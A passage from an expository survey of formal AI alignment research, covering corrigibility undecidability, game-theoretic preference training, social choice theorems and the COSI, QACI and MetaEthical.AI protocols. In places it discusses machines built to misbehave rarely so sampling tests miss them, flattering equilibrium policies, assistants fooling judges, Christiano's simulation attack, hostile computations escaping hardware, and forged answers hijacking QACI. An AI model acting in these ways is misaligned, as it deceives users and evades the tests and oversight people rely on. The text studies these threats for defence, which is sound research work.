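Someone might tamper with the machine and replace its scores, and Nayebi shows that no algorithm can decide, for every possible machine and environment, whether the machine will ever violate corrigibility. Given any computer program, one can build a machine that violates corrigibility if the program halts and does nothing otherwise. An algorithm that could always tell whether such a machine was safe could also tell whether any program halts, which Turing proved impossible. The theorem does not rule out proving that a particular machine is safe, or designing machines so that such proofs are easy to find.

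The problem becomes decidable if the inspector asks only about a fixed number of steps. If neither the machine nor its environment acts at random, the inspector can run them for that many steps. Nayebi states the stronger result that, in this finite case, an efficient randomized algorithm can decide whether the probability of a violation is exactly zero, and the machine's owner can prove the answer without revealing the machine's code.

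The claim about efficiency is hard to believe if taken literally. Consider a machine that guesses a solution to a difficult logic puzzle at random and misbehaves only if the guess is correct. The probability of a violation is zero exactly when the puzzle has no solution, so the algorithm could determine efficiently whether any such puzzle has a solution, which few computer scientists think is possible. A sampling test can establish something weaker. If 3,000 independent runs contain no violation, an inspector can be about 95% confident that violations occur in fewer than one run in a thousand. This bound is useful for an ordinary machine, but not for one built to misbehave rarely.

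### Training language models as players

Developers usually adapt language models to people's wishes with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare pairs of answers, the developers fit a numerical reward to the comparisons, and the model learns to produce answers with a high reward. A growing number of methods replace the reward with a game. *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work.

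In the basic game, two policies each answer the same prompt $x$, and the payoff to the first is the probability that a rater prefers its answer:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2)=\mathbb E\big[\Pr(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)\big],\qquad y_1\sim\pi_1,\ y_2\sim\pi_2.$$

The first policy is chosen to raise this number and the second to lower it. The game allows for circular preferences, which no reward can represent. Suppose raters prefer answer A to B 60% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. The game still has a solution, which is to give A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/2 and C with probability 1/6. This mixture wins half its comparisons against each answer.

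In practice, developers add a penalty for diverging from the original model. If the policies considered can produce the same answers as the original model, the penalized game has exactly one Nash equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. Without the penalty, an equilibrium policy wins at least half its comparisons against any other policy. With the penalty, that guarantee applies to the penalized score, so a policy that diverges further from the original model may beat the equilibrium policy more than half the time.

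There is also a measure of how far a policy is from equilibrium, called the duality gap:

$$\mathrm{Gap}(\pi)=\max_{\pi_1}J(\pi_1,\pi)-\min_{\pi_2}J(\pi,\pi_2).$$

For a policy that always gives answer A, the best opponent always gives C, and the gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The gap for the mixture is zero.

Researchers have also proved that several training algorithms converge, but in two different senses. For some algorithms, the policies may keep circling the equilibrium, and only their average over all of training approaches it. A developer would then have to deploy a blend of every version of the model. For others, such as INPO and COMAL, the final policy approaches the equilibrium, so the guarantee covers the model that people use. These theorems assume idealized updates and known preference probabilities. An engineer applying them to a large neural network still has to check how small the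 gap has become, and computing it exactly would require finding the best opponent among all possible policies.

Other methods have weaker guarantees. Many developers train a model against an attacker that searches for harmful prompts, or let models evaluate each other's answers. Some of these methods have theorems, such as a limit on regret when the data shift by a bounded amount, but Cai and colleagues note that many depend on assumptions that are hard to satisfy in realistic settings. They describe work on simulated societies and long-term change as theoretically less mature than work on preference learning.

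Unlike in assistance games, both players in these games are policies, and the human is only the judge. The model has no hidden parameter to learn about, so it has no reason to ask a question or wait for permission. If raters prefer a flattering answer to a true one, the equilibrium policy will give flattering answers.

Laidlaw and colleagues sketch how developers could train a language model in an assistance game instead. One model would play a user with a task hidden from the assistant, the assistant would talk with it over many turns, and a third model that knew the task would judge the result. For programming, the hidden task could be a set of tests the finished code must pass. The assistant would gain by asking clarifying questions and fixing bugs the user had not noticed. It would gain nothing by fooling the simulated user, though it might still gain by fooling the judge.

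## Combining the values of many people

An assistance game has one human, but a delivery drone affects its customer, its operator and everyone who lives under its route, and these people want different things. Economists study how to combine such preferences in social choice theory, and two of its theorems shape the debate in alignment. Harsanyi's theorem seems to show that a rational machine must add up people's utilities. Arrow's theorem shows that methods using only people's rankings of the options are severely limited.

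### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered $n$ people and an observer who judges on their behalf. Suppose that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that the observer's do too, and that the observer is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person is. Then, apart from a constant, the observer's utility function is

$$U=w_1U_1+w_2U_2+\dots+w_nU_n$$

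for some fixed weights $w_i$. The third assumption means that $U$ can depend only on the list of individual expected utilities. Mixing two lotteries in some proportion mixes their lists, and their values of $U$, in the same proportion. A function that respects every such mixture is linear, apart from a constant. If the observer also prefers whatever everybody prefers, one can choose weights that are never negative.

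A forum post, *Harsanyi’s Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV*, replaces the observer with a machine and argues that an expected-utility machine built on any other formula will sometimes make a choice that everyone opposes. (CEV is Yudkowsky's proposal that an AI should do what humanity would want on reflection.) Suppose a machine can give all of a gift to Alice, for utilities of 10 to her and 0 to Bob, or all of it to Bob, for the reverse, or divide it wastefully, for 4 each. Designers who care about equality might score an outcome by the total minus the gap, which gives 0 if one person gets everything and 8 if the gift is divided. The machine then divides the gift, although Alice and Bob would both rather toss a coin for all of it, which gives each an expected utility of 5.

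Fairness is also a problem for the weighted sum. With equal weights, the machine is indifferent between tossing the coin and handing the gift to Alice. It can't prefer the toss to both outright gifts, because the toss is worth the average of the two. A commenter on the post imagines one agent that wants the universe turned into paperclips and another that wants staples, each with a 30% chance of winning a fight. A machine certain to side with one would leave the other worse off than a fight would. Someone replied that the two could toss a coin first and build whichever machine wins. That works, but the fairness then comes from their agreement, not from the machine's utility function.

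### Beliefs, scales and weights

The theorem assumes that everyone has the same beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) gives an example in which beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake they have not yet seen. A whole cake is worth 30 to either of them, half is worth 20, and none is worth 0. Alice is 90% sure that the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure that it is green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each of them expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 from splitting it. A robot that maximizes a fixed weighted sum of their utilities cannot give them both an expected 27. It splits the cake if Alice's share of the weight is between one third and two thirds, and outside that range it gives the whole cake to the same person whatever the colour.

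With different beliefs, a policy is *Pareto-optimal* (nobody can expect more unless somebody else expects less) only if it maximizes, at each step,

$$\sum_i w_i\,P_i(\text{observations so far})\;\mathbb E_i[U_i],$$

where $P_i$ and $\mathbb E_i$ come from person $i$'s own world-model. Suppose the initial weights are 0.5 each. When the cake turns out red, they become 0.45 for Alice and 0.05 for Bob. Giving Alice everything now scores 13.5 and splitting scores 10, so she gets the cake.

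These weights can change greatly. If Bob's world-model gives each observation half the probability that Alice's does, ten observations cut his weight relative to hers by a factor of 1,024, though his interests have not changed. Critch and Russell see the bet as an attraction, because each party expects to win it. They hope it could help persuade rival nations to share a powerful AI instead of racing to build their own, provided the losers still honour the contract.

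However, the unanimity behind the bet is suspect, because both people accept only because at least one of them is badly wrong about the probabilities. Whatever the colour, one person gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting the cake would give them 40 in total. One proposal, from the forum post, is to ask what everyone would want if they knew the probabilities as well as the machine did. *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) reviews economists' work on weaker unanimity conditions. Some of these conditions require the group's beliefs to be a weighted average of its members' beliefs. A robot that weighted the two people's interests equally and used any such average as its own belief would split the cake.

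Differences in patience also shift the weights. If Alice values a payoff a year away at 90% of its present worth and Bob at 50%, equal weights become about 6 to 1 in her favour after three years. *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards* (2023) concludes that a reward that depends only on the current state cannot represent such a compromise.

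The theorem does not determine the weights, which is a harder problem. Multiplying Alice's utility function by ten changes none of her choices, but it makes her count ten times as much in the sum. Harsanyi argued for equal weights, reasoning that someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group would weigh them all equally. But equal weights are meaningful only if everyone's utilities are on a common scale. One option is to set each person's worst outcome to 0 and best to 1, though one person's taste in music may then count as much as another's need for medicine.

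For reasons like these, Amartya Sen described Harsanyi's results as representation theorems with little ethical import. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, reply by assuming a separate utilitarian ranking, which scores riskless outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. They prove that, under this assumption, any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions ranks outcomes by a weighted version of that sum. The reply should satisfy someone who already thinks such sums make sense, but it does not determine the weights.

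The forum post also assumes a fixed population with fixed preferences. Without that assumption, people, and possibly the machine, could gain by creating, removing or altering others to shift the sum in their favor. The whole argument also depends on people having utility functions, which Zhi-Xuan and Kosoy dispute.

### Rankings without numbers

We can avoid comparing utilities by asking people only for rankings. Suppose one voter ranks three options A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The majority preferences therefore form a cycle, so a machine can't use them to identify the best option.

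In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved a theorem about rules that turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking. If the group prefers A to B whenever everyone does, and its ranking of A and B depends only on how people rank those two, then the rule is a dictatorship, meaning there is one person whose strict preferences the group always follows.

The usual escape is to let the group's ranking of A and B depend on other options too. Many rules do this, and they disagree. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, give an example with 23 voters:

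| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
| 2 | C | B | A |

A developer's choice of voting rule may determine which option wins. The Borda count, which awards two points for each first place and one for each second, gives C 25 points, B 24 and A 20, so C wins. Instant runoff eliminates C, which has the fewest first places, and A then beats B by 12 to 11. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest majority in the cycle, A's over B, so B wins.

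### Two people on a circle

In 1980 Graciela Chichilnisky replaced Arrow's condition about pairs of options with continuity. Her approach treats preferences as points of a space, with similar preferences close together. Suppose a drone will cross an open field, and two people each report the heading they want it to take. Headings form a circle. We would like a rule $F$ that turns two headings into one and is

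- *continuous*, with no sudden jumps;
- *anonymous*: $F(x,y)=F(y,x)$;
- *unanimous*: $F(x,x)=x$.

No such rule exists. In the proof, the two reports vary continuously and return to where they began. The result then does the same, and along the way it makes a whole number of net clockwise turns, called its *degree*. Gradually changing the route the reports take cannot change the degree, because a whole number cannot change by a small amount.

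1. Keep the second person's heading at north and turn the first person's once clockwise. The result makes $k$ turns, for some whole number $k$.
2. By anonymity, it also makes $k$ turns if we keep the first heading at north and turn the second.
3. Turn both headings together. By unanimity, the result makes exactly one turn.
4. Draw the two angles as the sides of a square. Turning both together follows the diagonal, while turning first one and then the other follows two edges between the same corners. We can slide the diagonal onto those edges, so both routes give the same number of turns:

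$$1=k+k=2k.$$

No whole number satisfies this equation. With $n$ people the equation is $1=nk$, which has no whole-number solution for any $n$ above one. *On the homotopy type of choice spaces* (Samaga, 2018) gives the general form of the argument, which is due to Shmuel Weinberger.

The natural rule is to fly halfway between the two headings, but then a small change in one heading can cause a large change in the drone's. If Bob's heading stays at 0° while Alice's turns clockwise to 179°, the drone flies at 89.5°. When Alice's heading reaches 181°, the shorter way round from Bob's heading to hers is counterclockwise, so the drone's heading jumps to 270.5°.

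Expected-utility preferences over three outcomes also form a circle, if we leave out total indifference. A person's preferences fix their utilities only up to shifting and positive rescaling. We can shift the three utilities so that they sum to zero, which makes them a point in a plane. Rescaling then changes only the point's distance from the origin, so only its direction matters. Harsanyi's sum avoids the impossibility by giving each direction a length as well. The length represents how strong one person's preferences are compared with another's, which the preferences themselves do not determine.

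### Spaces without holes

Chichilnisky and Heal showed in *Necessary and sufficient conditions for a resolution of the social choice paradox* (1983) that a continuous, anonymous and unanimous rule exists for every number of people exactly when the space of preferences is *contractible*, meaning that one can shrink it continuously to a point without leaving it. A disc is contractible, but a circle is not, because of the hole in its middle, and neither is the surface of a ball.

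Averaging proves the easy half for convex spaces such as the disc. If each person reports a heading and a strength between 0 and 1, each report is a point in a disc, and we can take the ordinary average of these points. As two reports of equal strength approach opposite headings, their average shrinks smoothly towards "no preference".

The theorem holds under regularity conditions that Lauwers (1999) sets out in *Topological social choice*. A continuous path must join any two preferences, and the space must be a *parafinite CW complex*. Such a space is built from points, segments, discs and their higher-dimensional counterparts, with finitely many pieces in each dimension and each piece glued along its edge to lower-dimensional ones. Without this finiteness condition, the number of turns can be a fraction, so $1=2k$ can have a solution. For a complex with finitely many pieces in total, Weinberger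 showed that if a rule exists for even one group size of two or more, then each connected part of the space must be contractible.

These results require preferences that can vary smoothly, whereas voters usually rank a short list of options. *A Topological Condition for Aggregation on Weak Preference Domains* (Fang, 2026) extends the idea to rankings of finitely many options with ties allowed. With three options, the six strict rankings become arcs of a circle, and the six rankings with one tie become the points where the arcs meet. With $n$ options, the rankings form a sphere of dimension $n-2$. The ranking that ties all the options has to be excluded because it would fill the hole in the sphere.

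Fang replaces continuity with *face-monotonicity*, which means that if people replace some strict comparisons with ties, the group ranking may change only by replacing strict comparisons with ties. A unanimous, anonymous and face-monotonic rule can exist only if every connected part of the space of permitted rankings is contractible. So no such rule handles all rankings of three or more options. It is not known whether contractibility is also sufficient in this setting.

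The Borda count shows why one might want the condition. In the three-voter circle, each option scores 3, and suppose ties are broken alphabetically, so the group ranking is A, B, C. If the first voter instead reports a tie between A and B, still ahead of C, the scores become 2.5, 3.5 and 3, and the ranking becomes B, C, A, which moves A from first place to last. If the top two options advance to a final, a first voter who is indifferent between A and B does better to claim to prefer A to B, because reporting the tie would send C to the final instead of A.

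Restricting the permitted rankings can make it possible to meet all three conditions. If everyone agrees on which option is worst, one rule that meets them keeps only what all the rankings share. For example, it combines A, B, C and B, A, C into a tie between A and B, ahead of C. However, this rule gives little guidance when people disagree. Preferences are *single-peaked* if the options lie along a line and each person likes them less the further they are from a favourite. The space of single-peaked preferences is also contractible, and for three options Fang constructs a rule based on the median. For more than three, it is unclear whether a rule that meets the conditions always exists.

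### Finding the link that fails

*Localizing Preference Aggregation Conflicts* (Sargsyan, 2026) uses a *sheaf* to identify which agents in a particular network are in conflict, which an impossibility theorem doesn't do. A sheaf attaches data to each part of a network, along with rules for comparing neighbouring parts. Here, each agent has a ranking of the options it can see, and a link joins two agents that have options in common. A link is bad if the two agents rank their common options differently.

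| Agent | Its ranking | Link to the next agent | Options in common | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A, B, C | 1 to 2 | B, C | Both put B first |
| 2 | B, C, D | 2 to 3 | C, D | Both put C first |
| 3 | C, D, A | 3 to 1 | A, C | Agent 3 puts C first, agent 1 puts A first |

Only the link between agents 3 and 1 is bad. If agent 3 moves A to the top of its list, the ranking A, B, C, D fits all three agents.

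Checking each link between two agents can miss a conflict among three or more. Suppose the first agent sees only A and B and prefers A, the second sees B and C and prefers B, and the third sees C and A and prefers C. Each pair of agents shares only one option, so no link is bad, but no single ranking fits all three. Sargsyan catches such cases by merging all the agents' comparisons into one graph, with an arrow from the better option to the worse for each comparison. A common ranking exists exactly when the graph has no loop. With 12 options and five agents, this test took about a millisecond, whereas trying every order would have taken an estimated 2.7 minutes.

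Sargsyan concedes that counting bad links does not require sheaf theory, but says the theory becomes useful for tracking conflicts as agents merge. The method is best suited to sources that should agree, such as raters who apply the same guidelines to different batches of answers. When applied to people with different values, it mostly confirms that they differ. In a simulation of 50 voters with varied preferences over eight options, 174 of 179 links were bad.

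### Should a machine's values vary continuously?

Chichilnisky's continuity condition is controversial. Lauwers points out that every rule is continuous if we treat all distinct preferences as far apart, which may be natural when there are only a few candidates. But when preferences vary by degrees, nobody can report or observe them exactly, so it seems reasonable to require that small errors not change the result much. The case for this requirement is especially strong when a machine estimates people's values from noisy behaviour.

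How much a jump matters depends on where it occurs. Suppose each person's satisfaction is the cosine of the angle between the heading they want and the one the drone takes, so that it ranges from 1 to −1. Under the halfway rule, misreading Alice's 179° as 181° sends the drone the opposite way, but total satisfaction falls only from 0.017 to −0.017, because both directions are nearly at right angles to what Alice and Bob want and so are about equally poor. A rule that averages headings as numbers from 0 to 360 can do much worse. If Alice wants 1° and Bob wants 359°, it sends the drone due south when both want to go almost due north, and nearly the whole range of satisfaction is lost. It makes more sense to require that a rule lose little satisfaction wherever it jumps than to forbid jumps.

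A machine can also randomize. If the drone tosses a coin between the two headings, its probabilities vary continuously with the reports, and the rule is anonymous and unanimous. The impossibility theorem does not apply because the rule produces a probability distribution over headings rather than a single heading. Conitzer and colleagues suggest something similar for language models, which already answer partly at random. On a controversial question, a mixture of answers may represent people better than any single answer. Randomizing is less attractive when the action is irreversible and one outcome is terrible for somebody.

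### Votes over feedback, or agreed standards

Developers who train language models on human feedback already aggregate preferences, often without choosing a rule. In some standard versions, fitting one reward to comparisons from many raters amounts to a Borda count, which gives an answer one point each time a rater ranks it above another answer. Adding a near-duplicate of one answer can change which answer wins, and near-duplicates are common among a chatbot's candidate answers. Suppose 60 raters prefer answer X to answer Y, and 40 prefer Y. X wins, 60 points to 40. If we add a copy of Y that every rater likes slightly less than Y, X scores 120 points and Y scores 60 + 80 = 140, so Y wins.

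Conitzer and colleagues propose making the rule for combining people's judgments explicit. Before training the reward model, developers could have a jury rank the answers to each prompt and combine the rankings with a chosen voting rule. Alternatively, they could train a model to predict how different kinds of people would rate an answer, apply it to a representative sample of the population, and combine the predicted ratings. They could also simulate a vote each time the system answers.

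The choice of rule also affects whether raters have a reason to exaggerate. Suppose one rater thinks an answer deserves 3 out of 10 and two others give it 6. By reporting 0 instead of 3, the first rater lowers the average from 5 to 4, which is closer to the rating they wanted. The median stays at 6 either way. It is also continuous, anonymous and unanimous, which is possible because ratings lie on a line, and a line is contractible. But no voting rule can determine who the raters should be, and where people differ deeply, building several systems may be better than imposing one compromise on everyone.

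Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to aligning AI with aggregate preferences at all. If most raters are insensitive to some form of discrimination, counting every judgment equally trains the system to cause that harm, so perhaps the judgments of the people most affected should count for more, or those people should have a veto. A single AI that maximized humanity's total utility would face the computational problems of central planning. Developers also have little incentive to build an impartial one, and trying to build it would concentrate enormous power.

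A *contractualist* approach would have the people affected by each kind of AI system negotiate the standards it must follow, much as self-driving cars follow the rules of the road. An assistant would serve its user within limits that protect everyone else. Agreeing on a limited set of rules is easier than agreeing on a scale that compares every outcome for everyone. If people can't agree and the system hardly affects outsiders, each party can run its own.

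The approach avoids a complete group ranking, but some of the same difficulties return when people rank the candidate rules differently. What each side will accept also depends on what happens if talks fail, so a party that can do well without an agreement has an advantage. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that machines could often follow norms that people *would* agree to, which avoids negotiating every case. Whoever builds the model that predicts this agreement must then make assumptions about what counts as a fair starting point, and these may matter as much as Harsanyi's weights.

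## Alignment protocols stated in mathematics

An *alignment protocol* is a formal description of an AI design, together with the assumptions under which the AI should act on human values. It must state how a machine gets from data about the world to what somebody wants, whereas an assistance game gives one player the human's payoff and a voting rule starts from rankings that people report. Vanessa Kosoy, Tamsin Leake and June Ku have each tried to specify this whole process, but none of them has proved that a machine built to their specification would be aligned.

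### Doing what people want better than they can

Kosoy's protocol is Computational Superimitation (COSI), formerly called Physicalist Superimitation. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* defines *superimitation* as a machine receiving another agent's policy and pursuing that agent's goals significantly better than the agent itself does. Inverse reinforcement learning usually aims only to match the agent being imitated, or to do better by being less noisy.

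The more room there is to improve on how someone pursues a goal, the harder it is to infer the goal from their behavior. Suppose an operator plans 100 drone flights, choosing the shortest route for 90 and a detour past a lake for the other 10. A machine can save her time only on the 10 detours, but those detours are also evidence that she may not want to save time. Replacing a detour with the shortest route gains her 5 points if the detour was a mistake, and loses her 5 if she likes to see the lake on the drone's camera. If the two explanations are equally likely, the expected improvement is zero. If she always chose the shortest route, there would be little doubt about her goal, but the machine would have nothing to improve. Kosoy expects inference to become exact only as an agent's score on ADAM, the measure of agency, goes to infinity, and an agent with an infinite score is already optimal.

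The machine therefore needs some advantage over the original. It could have more sensors and ways to act, and apply her utility function to its own observations. But a machine serving someone who loves sunsets might then just point its own camera at one. If it instead acts alongside her and scores what *she* observes, it might fit her with a headset that shows a convincing sunset. A utility function over the world itself could avoid both failures, but Kosoy still finds extra sensors and ways to act a disappointing advantage, because a superhuman machine should also think better.

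The proposed answer is superior computation. Kosoy is developing a theory of *metacognitive agents*, which treats running a computation much like taking an action. A faster computer is then an advantage in itself. Suppose the operator has to plan a round trip with 20 deliveries. There are about $2.4\times10^{18}$ possible orders, too many for her to check. Her trips are 10% longer than the shortest ones, but about as short as anyone could manage by hand in an hour. Someone who wants a short trip and has limited time would be expected to plan trips like these, so a machine could infer that goal and then find a shorter trip.

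This seems to be the right kind of answer, because much of what people want from a capable assistant is what they would choose if they could work it out. But it requires a good model of what a person can work out. An observer who overestimates the operator's planning ability will mistake her errors for preferences. The lake detours also remain ambiguous, because a lack of computing power does not explain them.

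### Finding the user in a model of the universe

Superimitation assumes that the machine has the original's policy, but nobody can supply that policy directly. Observing people shows only what they did, while a policy also covers what they would have done in other situations. It is also unclear whether a person's inputs and outputs are at the retina and the muscles or at the edge of the brain. If engineers attach sensors to the muscles, the AI may learn to refer to the sensors instead of the person.

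COSI avoids attaching anything to the person by defining the user inside the AI's own hypotheses about the universe. Kosoy gives these steps for each hypothesis $h$:

1. Use infra-Bayesian physicalism to determine which computations the universe runs.
2. Use ADAM to determine which of those computations are agents. An agent here is a program, so finding it also gives its responses to situations that never arose.
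3. Identify the user from cause and effect. For example, the AI could start up in a room with one person, who reads its output on a terminal while it watches through a camera. During the AI's early history, no other agent influences it, and is influenced by it, so quickly and directly.
4. Discard the hypothesis if it contains no user or more than one.
5. Infer the user's utility function $U_h$.

The AI then follows the policy

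$$\pi^*=\arg\max_\pi\sum_h P(h)\,\mathbb E[U_h\mid h,\pi].$$

Step 3 also identifies when the AI begins to influence the user. The AI imitates only the user as they were before that moment, so it has no incentive to change them into someone easier to satisfy. The step fails if something else in the room passes the test for agency. Kosoy compares this to the film *The Fly*, in which a scientist steps into a teleporter without noticing an insect inside.

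The sum also depends on how one scales each $U_h$. Harsanyi's weights raise the same difficulty, though here the people are possible versions of a single user. Kosoy wants to refine the sum for a different reason, which is that the possible users might all do better by making concessions to one another. The refined version keeps $\pi^*$ as a fallback and picks the policy that maximizes the product of the users' gains over it, known as the Nash bargaining solution. Rescaling a utility function does not change which policy maximizes the product, but the fallback still depends on the scales. Kosoy leaves the problem of serving several people at once "as an exercise to the reader".

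### Hostile hypotheses

The guarantee that Kosoy wants is that the AI approximately maximizes

$$\mathbb E_{P_H}[U_H],$$

where $U_H$ is the user's utility function and $P_H$ the user's own beliefs. It may seem better to give the AI more accurate beliefs than the user's. But someone deciding which AI to run can judge the options only by their own beliefs, and an AI that starts from those beliefs can still collect more evidence and reach better conclusions.

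The condition on beliefs is meant to exclude hostile hypotheses. In an attack that Paul Christiano described, beings in another universe run many simulations that reproduce exactly what a powerful AI observes. An AI that judges hypotheses by how simply they predict its own observations may conclude that it is probably in one of these simulations. It then has a reason to please the simulators, who control what happens to it next. The simulators have less reason to simulate the user, so the user would not share that conclusion.

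Kosoy's defence relies on the *Physicalist Agreement Conjecture*, which says that two physicalist agents in the same universe will reach similar conclusions if they start with similar priors and share most of their evidence. Suppose simulators want to deceive Alice, who observes Bob closely. They must simulate Bob too in order to reproduce her observations. If Bob is a physicalist, he regards a simulation of himself as being him just as much as the original is, so he should take the possibility of a simulation as seriously as Alice does. If Alice is the AI and Bob is the user, the AI ends up with beliefs that the user would endorse.

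The conjecture is informal and unproved. The simulators might need only a crude copy of Bob that does not count as him. Kosoy replies that the copy would have to be good enough to fool the AI, and that one could make the agent detector accept crude copies. The second reply seems risky, because a looser detector would give simulators more freedom to invent a user whose values suit them. The defence also assumes that the user's prior resembles the AI's. Enough evidence can correct a modest difference, unless the AI takes an irreversible step first.

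Another attack comes from the AI's own computations. An AI that is certain its calculations have no side effects might simulate a hostile agent in detail, and that agent might find a flaw in the hardware and escape. Kosoy suggests that slightly randomizing the code the AI runs could help rule this out.

### Asking a question that nobody sent

Leake doubted that an early version of Kosoy's protocol would pick out the right part of a person's mind, and proposed the *question-answer counterfactual interval* (QACI) instead. Before the AI starts work, a person receives a file of random data (the "question"), spends a day with it and writes a file in reply. The AI's goal depends on what the person *would* have written if the file had contained something else, such as a request for a good way to score the AI's actions. The person could reply with a formula, or spend the day making progress and ask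 for the result to be included in another imagined question.

Leake and Persson, in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*, write the QACI goal as a single mathematical expression. Its inputs are the question file, a finite list of possible actions, and two large collections of data, one from before the question and one from after it, that help locate the AI in the universe. These collections might include the AI's code, an explanation of the plan and a copy of Wikipedia.

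The expression sums over possible universes, giving simpler ones more weight. Within each universe, it looks for a pair of programs $f$ and $g$ that can take the question out of a state of the world $w$ and put a different one in:

$$f(w)=(q,\tau),\qquad w'=g(q',\tau).$$

Here $q$ is the real question, $\tau$ is everything else in the world and $q'$ is the new question, which must have the same length as $q$. In practice, $f$ might amount to reading certain addresses in a certain laptop's memory. The expression then runs the universe forward from $w'$, finds the person's answer and evaluates it as mathematics to get a score for every action.

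Someone could try to hijack the process by planting copies of the question file elsewhere, with their own answers. Leake and Persson therefore favour simple, fast programs, look for the question before the second collection of data, and prefer the nearest match in time. Genuine answers also carry a signature that would take too much computation for the AI, or a program like $f$, to produce. Without it, a program might make up an answer instead of reading one. But Leake and Persson assume that a suitable signature function exists, and it would have to withstand a superintelligence's attempts to forge it. An earlier post, *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, warns that most programs will return garbage when someone changes the question, and that the garbage could outweigh the real answers.

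QACI needs no theory of human values, because it uses whatever the person would write instead. Orthogonal, the organization where Leake and Persson developed it, acknowledges that if the person wanted to maximize diamonds, so would the AI. QACI therefore depends less than COSI on a model of the mind, but more on the person. A detour past the lake needs no interpretation if the person can explain it. However, the person must also write a formula that still gives good results when a very capable machine maximizes it, and a mistake like Carey's reversed sign would become part of the AI's goal.

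### Values by a brain's own standards

In *25 Min Talk on MetaEthical.AI with Questions from Stuart Armstrong* (2021), Ku objects to relying on what a simulated person would say, arguing that the simulation includes the person's biases as well as their moral reasoning. Over a long simulation, the person might grow wiser, but they might also stagnate or slowly go mad in their strange circumstances. Ku was criticizing an older proposal by Christiano, but the criticism also applies to long chains of QACI questions.

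Ku's alternative, MetaEthical.AI, starts from a complete causal model of the world and of the adult human brains in it. *New MetaEthical.AI Summary and Q&A at UC Berkeley* (2019) outlines the steps. The AI first finds the decision algorithm that each brain implements. This requires a translation $m$ from brain states to states of the algorithm such that

$$m(T(s))=D(m(s)),$$

where $T$ advances the brain by one step and $D$ advances the algorithm. One can therefore translate first and then advance, or advance first and then translate, and get the same result. Many algorithms may meet this condition, so the AI prefers those that compress the brain's workings, explain as much as possible, and make its beliefs coherent and its choices rational.

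Ku's algorithm includes *higher-order* preferences, which are standards for deciding what to value. Suppose Ana wants revenge on a neighbour who she thinks cut down her tree, and one of her standards is to give up desires that rest on false beliefs. The AI simulates many ways her life could continue. In one, she learns that a storm felled the tree and loses interest in revenge. In another, she loses interest because of a head injury. The first continuation counts for much more because her own standards produced the change. The AI combines her values from all the continuations, weighting each by how well it meets her standards, how much she remains the same agent and how likely it is. It then restates these values in terms of facts about the world and combines them across people.

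A commenter asked how to tell a distortion from a value, since one person's bias may be another's taste. Ku answered that a distortion is any change in values that the person's own standards did not produce. This definition is clear, but it gives the AI little to work with if someone's standards require keeping all their present opinions. The objection to simulated people also still partly applies, because Ku concedes in the same exchange that brains are too messy for the AI to extract the standards and apply them directly. The AI therefore still has to simulate continuations and rely on the weights to exclude the bad ones.

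Another commenter found a more technical mistake. The original specification combined people's rankings of outcomes, but a ranking does not determine whether a middling outcome is better than a coin toss between the best and the worst. Ku agreed and planned to use preferences over lotteries instead. A reader could hardly have found this mistake in a less precise, informal proposal.

| | COSI | QACI | MetaEthical.AI |
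|---|---|---|---|
| **Inputs** | A prior over universes and a setting that singles out the user | A prior over universes, a question file, identifying data and a list of actions | A complete causal model of the world and its brains |
| **What stands for the user's values** | The utility function that best explains the user's program as an agent | The scores the person would write if asked | The values each brain would reach by its own standards |
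| **Guarantee sought** | The AI maximizes the user's utility, given the user's beliefs | Pursuing the scores leads to a good world | The AI does what people ought to program it to do |
| **What exists** | An informal list of steps, with key conjectures unproved | A mathematical expression with some parts assumed, and no theorem about its safety | Code for an unlimited computer, and no theorem about its safety |

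### The human model

All three protocols make substantial assumptions about people. COSI assumes that a person is close enough to an agent with a utility function. The agreement conjecture also requires the user to be a physicalist agent, and it is unclear whether people are. Someone who treats their own viewpoint as special may not share the AI's conclusions about simulations.

Kosoy replies that a useful model need not be exact. The sun has no exact centre of mass, because it is unclear which particles belong to it, but astronomers can still use the idea. If a person turns out to be better described as several agents, or as one agent whose preferences change over time, the theory can be extended to cover that. Those several agents may also cooperate so well that they act as one.

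The comparison with the sun is limited. Any reasonable way of deciding which particles belong to the sun puts its centre in nearly the same place, but nobody has shown that reasonable ways of inferring a person's utility function agree so closely. A machine that optimizes hard may find the outcomes on which the inferred functions differ most.

Ku's critics raise a related problem in the discussion of the 2021 talk. A thermostat's goal depends on whether its switch controls a heater or an air conditioner, so perhaps a brain's goals also depend on what lies outside it. Ku answers that people refer to outside things by reasoning about what causes their sensations, and that this reasoning happens inside the brain. A critic then asks who is supposed to find such an explanation better. A machine with unlimited computing power could predict every neuron's activity without mentioning desires. Ku's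 rules select an explanation for such a machine, but the choice of rules is a philosophical judgement that no brain scan could confirm.

### A target that nobody can compute

No computer could carry out any of these specifications. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* describes its formula as "highly uncomputable". In a discussion of *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (2019), Ku says that Kolmogorov complexity is the only uncomputable part of the code and could be replaced with a finite approximation, but that the running time of the rest may be exponential several times over. Code written for an infinitely powerful computer is hard to test on a real one, so only about 42% of the procedures, mostly the easier ones, had automated tests.

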